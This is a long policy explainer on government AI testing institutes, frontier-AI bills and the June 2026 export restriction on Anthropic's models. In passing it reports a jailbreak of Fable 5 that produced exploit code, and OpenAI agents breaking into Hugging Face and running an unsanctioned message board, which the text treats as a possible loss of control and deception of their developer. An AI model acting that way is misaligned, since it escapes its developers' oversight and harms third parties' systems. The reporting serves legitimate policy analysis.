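The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's planned laws, the new government said it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation" but did not list an AI bill. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but don't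 run from day to day.

That would have solved the institute's two legal problems, its lack of power and its dependence on ministers. But the bill was repeatedly delayed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding it back partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had introduced his own bill to create an AI regulator, but bills from individual peers rarely pass without government support. As of late 2026, more than two years after the King's Speech, no law requires a developer to let the British institute test anything.

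### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which formally holds the powers. Those powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that binds any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The 400-billion-parameter model that would have been exempt from Biden's reporting duty, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would be well over the EU threshold.

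A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets that threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The AI Office can enforce these duties in stages, starting with a demand for documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to give access, which may include the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

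A company that refuses any of this, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office therefore has little track record to judge yet. The law also doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so even the strongest of these testers may start evaluating a model after its release.

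### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Most voluntary agreements, and rules that apply only when a model is released, would not cover those risks.

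New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers less time to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | developers of models with systemic risk | developers of models above 10^26 operations | large developers of frontier models |
| How fast | "without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
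| To whom | the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California the deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, replaces the law's vague deadline with specific ones, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries.

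None of these reports goes to the American or British institute. California officials may pass one on to the federal government, but they don't have to.

The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the break-in. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' unsanctioned message board might qualify, but a lawyer could argue either side. The voluntary code fits the case better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them.

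A developer can also meet a requirement to publish a document without saying much that is useful. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to make the company say more. New York's financial regulator can write some rules, but Bullock doubts that it could supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal department could.

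Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits, though its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by causing them the least trouble.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can already compel AI companies to answer questions. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

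The FTC didn't need a law about AI to do this because it has a general power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices in almost any business. If a company refuses to cooperate, the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demand. It can therefore demand records that CAISI can only request.

But an FTC investigation is a poor substitute for testing, because it usually looks back at what a company did or promised and won't show what next month's model can do. For a first deceptive practice, the FTC normally has to seek an order against the company and can fine it only for breaking that order later. The threat of investigation may also discourage companies from publishing detailed safety promises, since these give the FTC more statements to check for deception.

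### Bills to make the institute permanent

The narrowest proposals would give the American institute a legal basis and more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee unanimously approved one such bill, by Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, on 25 June 2026. The bill would write the institute into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The authorisation would set what Congress may spend, but a separate appropriation would still have to supply the money.

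Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would have given the institute more money than its British counterpart. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

Other bills have similar sections. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* covers the centre under a title on voluntary standards and evaluation tools. The House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu introduced, opens with a section on the centre.

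Bills that would make testing compulsory tend to bypass the institute. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that deployed an advanced system without taking part. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as another bill that would require evaluation before deployment. That bill mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it would do little to reveal whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

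### From a testing centre to a regulator, and back

In June 2026, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have turned the institute into a regulator. The draft takes its text on establishing the institute from the Senate bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but adds much more. It would have moved the institute out of NIST, made it a separate office in the Commerce Department, and given it $100 million a year for three years.

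The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the draft's new duties. Developers with revenue above $500 million would publish safety frameworks, much as they do in California. Critical safety incidents would have to be reported to the institute within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

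The compulsory checks would be run by private "independent verification organizations", licensed by the institute, which large developers would have to hire and give access to their records. Bullock's main worry about this part is that the draft doesn't make clear what happens if a verifier finds a company's precautions inadequate. The institute could punish a company for not hiring a verifier, but perhaps not for ignoring the verifier's advice.

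The narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, no longer included the institute. It gives its regulatory work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the definitions creates the position, with no authorised budget or special hiring powers. The new official would still have to write several sets of rules within 180 days. The post argues that building on the existing institute would be quicker.

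The bill is better designed in other respects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but counts later training as well as the original run. A company could not stay below the threshold by treating refinement as a separate run, as it might have done under the 2024 proposal for Biden's reporting rule. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control, while California's law counts a loss of control only if somebody is hurt, so the bill would more easily cover the Hugging Face break-in. But its definitions don't specify what losing control means.

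Under the bill, a company would count as a large developer if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a well-funded laboratory with little to sell yet, which California's revenue test could miss. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would need a licensed verifier.

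One weakness is that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so covering smaller models as training methods improve would take a new law.

### Who could stop a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the company used it only internally. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must also happen in one of several ways the bill specifies, such as through a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight.

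According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier that found such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and, after a written finding, a final order lasting up to 90 days. Renewing the final order would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on such grounds, so they could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they did in June 2026.

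In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes the draft as having a similar threshold for harm but a different procedure for blocking a model.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | the US institute, outside NIST | a new under secretary of commerce | Commerce Department |
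| Outside assessors | private, with a federal licence | private, with a federal licence | private, certifying themselves |
| Blocking a model | no emergency order, but courts can issue injunctions for violations | the commerce secretary orders it, and the company can appeal | Commerce must persuade a federal court first |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, sets out the objections. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The department could never set standards for evaluators, and Bullock predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit, as he fears they will in Illinois. Hashim credits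 the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escapes from containment and AI that automates AI research.

A good reason to involve a judge early is that a commerce secretary who could suspend a model alone might use that power against a company that had annoyed the president. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's own bad experience with the government. But a court case takes time, and someone might use the model in an attack before the court rules. The FRONTIER Act handles both dangers reasonably well, because the secretary can act at once but must be able to defend the order or it expires.

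Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

All three proposals would restrict state laws, and this may be the hardest part to settle. For three years, the June draft would override state rules specifically about developing AI models. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this clause made it harmful overall, because courts would probably apply it to far more than the few state laws on frontier safety. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers only transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, which is much closer to a fair exchange, provided the new federal office works.

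None of this is close to becoming law. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the energy and commerce committee. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

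### Should the testers also regulate?

Kyle's plan and the June draft would have given testers a share in regulation, while the FRONTIER Act would keep the two apart.

The usual argument for separating testing from regulation is that companies talk more freely to people who can't punish them. Separation also helps the science, because a tester can publish a tentative result and correct it a month later. A regulator's finding may end up in court, which encourages the regulator to stick to established methods, and those go out of date quickly in this field. A regulator that has accepted a company's precautions also has an incentive not to find that they were inadequate.

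The main argument for combining them is that few experts can test a frontier model well, and fewer will do it on a government salary. A separate regulator would have to compete with the institute for these experts or rely on its advice. Bullock adds that serious federal regulation may become necessary within a few years, and that an agency can't build the expertise for it in a few months. On this view it is better to start early, even with modest duties. Bullock admits that much depends on whether the Commerce Department would do the job properly, and that Lutnick has generally seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns.

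King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers licensed private verifiers because their methods can change without a new statute. This is an advantage over writing technical standards into law. But private verifiers would have trouble getting the classified information that some tests need, and the FRONTIER Act gives the institute no role in supplying it.

An institute can have the power to obtain information without the power to punish. NIST already has such a power over building failures. Under a law Congress passed in 2002, after the collapse of the World Trade Center, NIST can investigate serious failures, enter the site, take evidence and issue subpoenas. It then recommends changes to building codes, but other authorities decide whether to adopt and enforce them. The law also bars people from using NIST's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less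 reason to withhold information.

Congress could treat AI the same way by letting the institute demand access to the most capable models and records of serious incidents, while leaving fines and suspensions to another office. Companies would still be somewhat less candid because they would worry about what that office might learn, but they could no longer simply decline a test.

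## What happened when the Commerce Department restricted two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the last of the restrictions 18 days later.

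### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that would use it for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before the launch, the company worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers to test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them.

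Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary.

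The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

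Lutnick seems to have intended a complete shutdown, although his letter restricted only foreigners. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called him that evening after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### What the government feared

Officials thought the jailbreak gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts are consistent with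 Anthropic declining to withdraw the model on 90 minutes' notice.

The administration was already uneasy about who had access to the Mythos models. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version, then added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that one was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

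If those reports are right, Amazon's warning was only part of the reason for the order. They would also help explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, because a jailbreak of Fable 5 was not by itself a reason to take Mythos 5, a less protected model, away from vetted cyber defenders.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published after the dispute, reports the results of trying the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and China's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

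Anthropic said it had deliberately made Fable 5 refuse more requests than necessary. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, blocked many harmless cybersecurity tasks as a safety margin. Anthropic said Amazon had got past the block on harmless tasks but had not reached the model's dangerous abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

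Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who called the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents. CyberScoop found other specialists who agreed that nobody had shown how to reach the abilities that worried officials. The public evidence supports Anthropic on this point, though much of it comes from the company and the government has not published its own. Officials could still reasonably fear that somebody would later find a worse jailbreak, which Anthropic itself thought likely.

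Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection.

Anthropic accepted that the government should have the power to stop a release. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing for four kinds of risk: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three (quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). In its statement on 12 June, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute and grounded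 in technical facts.

### How an is-informed letter works

The department did not publish the letter, so lawyers at first had to infer its legal basis from Anthropic's description. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* and Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) both pointed to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, confirming that Lutnick had cited the Act, along with a related regulation. He did not explain how they applied to these models, so lawyers still have to infer this.

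Exporters usually consult public rules and a list of controlled items to find out whether they need a licence. BIS can also send a single company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular export now requires a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The regulation Lutnick cited lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or certain other countries will get the item. A company can apply for a licence, but officials start from a "presumption of denial", according to BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Lutnick also warned Anthropic of criminal and civil penalties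 if it did not comply.

The regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. The department may have reasoned that a spy can open an account from any country. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a memo by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

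Lutnick's other authority was a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", but only on technologies that the government has identified through a process with a public comment period. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process.

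Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He was comparing is-informed letters with ordinary licence applications, not discussing how the government identifies an emerging technology.

### Can a chatbot's answer be an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) defines a "deemed export" as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a German engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled designs in San Francisco, the employer has, in legal terms, exported them to Germany. Lawful permanent residents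 of the United States don't count as foreign persons under this rule.

Under the rule, an export order could apply to Anthropic's foreign employees in California. It is less clear that such an order could apply to ordinary users, because they never receive the model. They send a prompt to Anthropic's servers and get back an answer.

| What a foreign person in the US receives | Is it a deemed export? |
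|---|---|
| source code for controlled software | yes |
| object code, the version that a computer runs | no, the rule excludes it |
| use of software on somebody else's servers | no, according to earlier BIS opinions |
| a copy of a model's weights | probably, if the weights are controlled |
| answers from a model on its developer's servers | disputed, but Lutnick's letter treated access as an export |

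Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department might defend its position by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But engineers can also partly reconstruct source code from object code, and the rule still excludes object code. The mere possibility of extracting something valuable therefore doesn't seem to be enough for the rule to apply.

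Rozenshtein suggests instead that an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might be controlled, because the rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. This could justify restricting some answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To defend that, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

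The letter treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, which Mayer Brown notes the department had never done. It also treated remote use as an export, although the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the department did not already have that power.

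Charlie Bullock said the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but wrote before the text was public. The critics seem to have the better case on remote access. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

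### How the controls came off

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington within two days. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in routine coding.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and for a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned before Fable 5, probably because the government could vet a hundred organisations but not the whole public. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement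 for both models, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to lend staff for the tests. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, contribute computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued its existing work with CAISI.

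Anthropic also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would have given both sides a specific claim to test, though the government could still have disagreed.

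### What CAISI contributed

There is no good public evidence that CAISI's tests led to the order. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessing such risks. He did not say that CAISI had recommended the restrictions.

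Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as "only peripherally involved". CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. In Transformer's account, CAISI's involvement mattered much less than the struggle for influence among Bessent, Sacks, the White House chief of staff and others close to the president. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it realised there was a problem, but Axios did not report who ran them or whether they finished before Lutnick sent the letter.

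CAISI had more influence on the withdrawal. According to the same official, Anthropic at first said it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, so the company made more. The heads of several agencies then approved the result one by one.

In Anthropic's more flattering account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts may be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have a particular gap. But if CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the original order is harder to justify.

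### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 to approved partners first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' source said the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

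OpenAI agreed, and began its limited preview on the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reported that the company objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". CAISI did further testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decided when to release their models. This was legally correct, since OpenAI had received a request, not a licence requirement. But a week earlier Lutnick had publicly described working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

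The administration treated the two companies differently, but this doesn't prove favouritism, because their situations also differed. OpenAI had not yet released its model and agreed to wait, whereas Anthropic's was already in public use and the company had resisted withdrawing it. The government has not published its criteria, so nobody outside it can tell how much these differences affected its decisions.

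### Testing beside a power to restrict

CAISI was well placed to examine the central technical question in June, whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. But Lutnick had no duty to ask CAISI, wait for its answer or follow it. The testers gained influence once officials needed someone to judge whether Anthropic's repairs worked, though the officials could still have ignored them.

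The department's power also affects voluntary cooperation with CAISI. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June executive order. As a result, more developers may agree to tests, but they may also share less. Amazon raised the alarm, so there is no sign that Anthropic suffered for being candid with CAISI, but working with government testers before the launch did not protect it.

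Export controls are also a clumsy way to fix a safeguard. BIS can only require a licence or lift the requirement, so the government had to negotiate the repair under the threat of keeping the models offline. On 3 August, five U.S. senators asked the administration what legal authority it had to demand changes to a model this way. They also asked what role CAISI had, how a company could challenge a decision, and whether unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. The order could not restrict Kimi K2.7, which anyone could already download.

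Kessler presented the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that CAISI lead the evaluations and that Congress define each agency's role. These changes would help most if the official who can restrict a model also had to obtain a written technical finding first, or within a few days in an emergency. CAISI could then have run the same comparison with other models as Anthropic did, and Lutnick would have had to respond to it.

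## Who controls the institutes, and what may they publish?

Government testers' findings are only useful if the testers can reach them without political pressure and other people can read them. In 2026 the US institute had three heads in four months, officials told it to stop publishing some of its work, and its staff reportedly began answering to the White House. The British institute also answers to politicians, but it has kept publishing results about named American models.

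### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he left the job after four days. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove him, while MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign. By 23 April the department had named Chris Fall instead, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

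Burns was probably removed mainly because he had worked at Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of it. The department's statement, as The Daily Signal quotes it, praised Fall's "scientific leadership" and did not mention a conflict of interest, though a government could reasonably hesitate to let a recent Anthropic employee oversee tests of Anthropic's models and its rivals'. The administration's objections to Anthropic did not extend to its products either, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview at the time.

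Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. The April statement had called him "the next Director", and the part quoted by The Daily Signal mentioned no time limit. Some press reports said the White House had forced him out too. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

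Arvind Raman then became acting director while remaining director of NIST, a job he had started three weeks earlier. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that there still wasn't one. An acting director who also runs an agency has less time for the institute, and probably less standing to resist an instruction from the White House.

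### Who the staff answer to

Formally, the institute's staff answer to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. But according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The report appeared on 12 October and dated the invitation to six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal.

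The Information also reported a plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

Four weeks later, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. The two reports are consistent, but both rely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the institute. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a transfer, which would normally leave documents for Congress to examine. NIST also remains formally responsible for decisions that others may have made.

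Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar in October. At least five officials now have some claim to direct a very small office: Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton.

Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the findings, but there is much better evidence that officials have withheld some.

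### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

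The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. In a vaguer public comment, Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

The order doesn't require the pause or mention CAISI. The Journal's sources described a struggle over who gets to review models. The order was a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. That overlap suggests another possible motive for the pause, since a public CAISI report could contradict the new group's secret verdict on the same model.

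In a letter dated 26 June, Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow officials to withhold sensitive details. His office released the letter four days later with a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the National Security Agency's part in testing and accepted that foreign governments might try to steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

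Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, the institute's nominal boss. He evidently thought the White House was making the decision, more than three months before the press reported the invitation to co-manage.

In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to explain the departures of Burns and Fall, the block on publishing assessments, and CAISI's removal of documents about its testing agreements. Khanna wanted answers by 1 September. Transformer had reported that the Commerce Department took down the web section on the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, without explanation. In early December, NIST's list of news about the institute still had no entry for the agreements.

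### What has appeared since June

NIST has published several pieces of the institute's work since the June instruction, so ABC News's November report that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. One of those pieces came out after the ABC story.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | assessment of GLM-5.2 | capabilities, safeguards and security of a Chinese model |
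| 23 July | joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute | hacking abilities of a Chinese model |
| 17 September | assessment of GLM-5.3 | hacking abilities of a Chinese model |
| between the autumn renaming and 24 November | practices for incident readiness and response | guidance for developers training and testing models |
| 24 November | draft practices for uplift studies | guidance on test methods |

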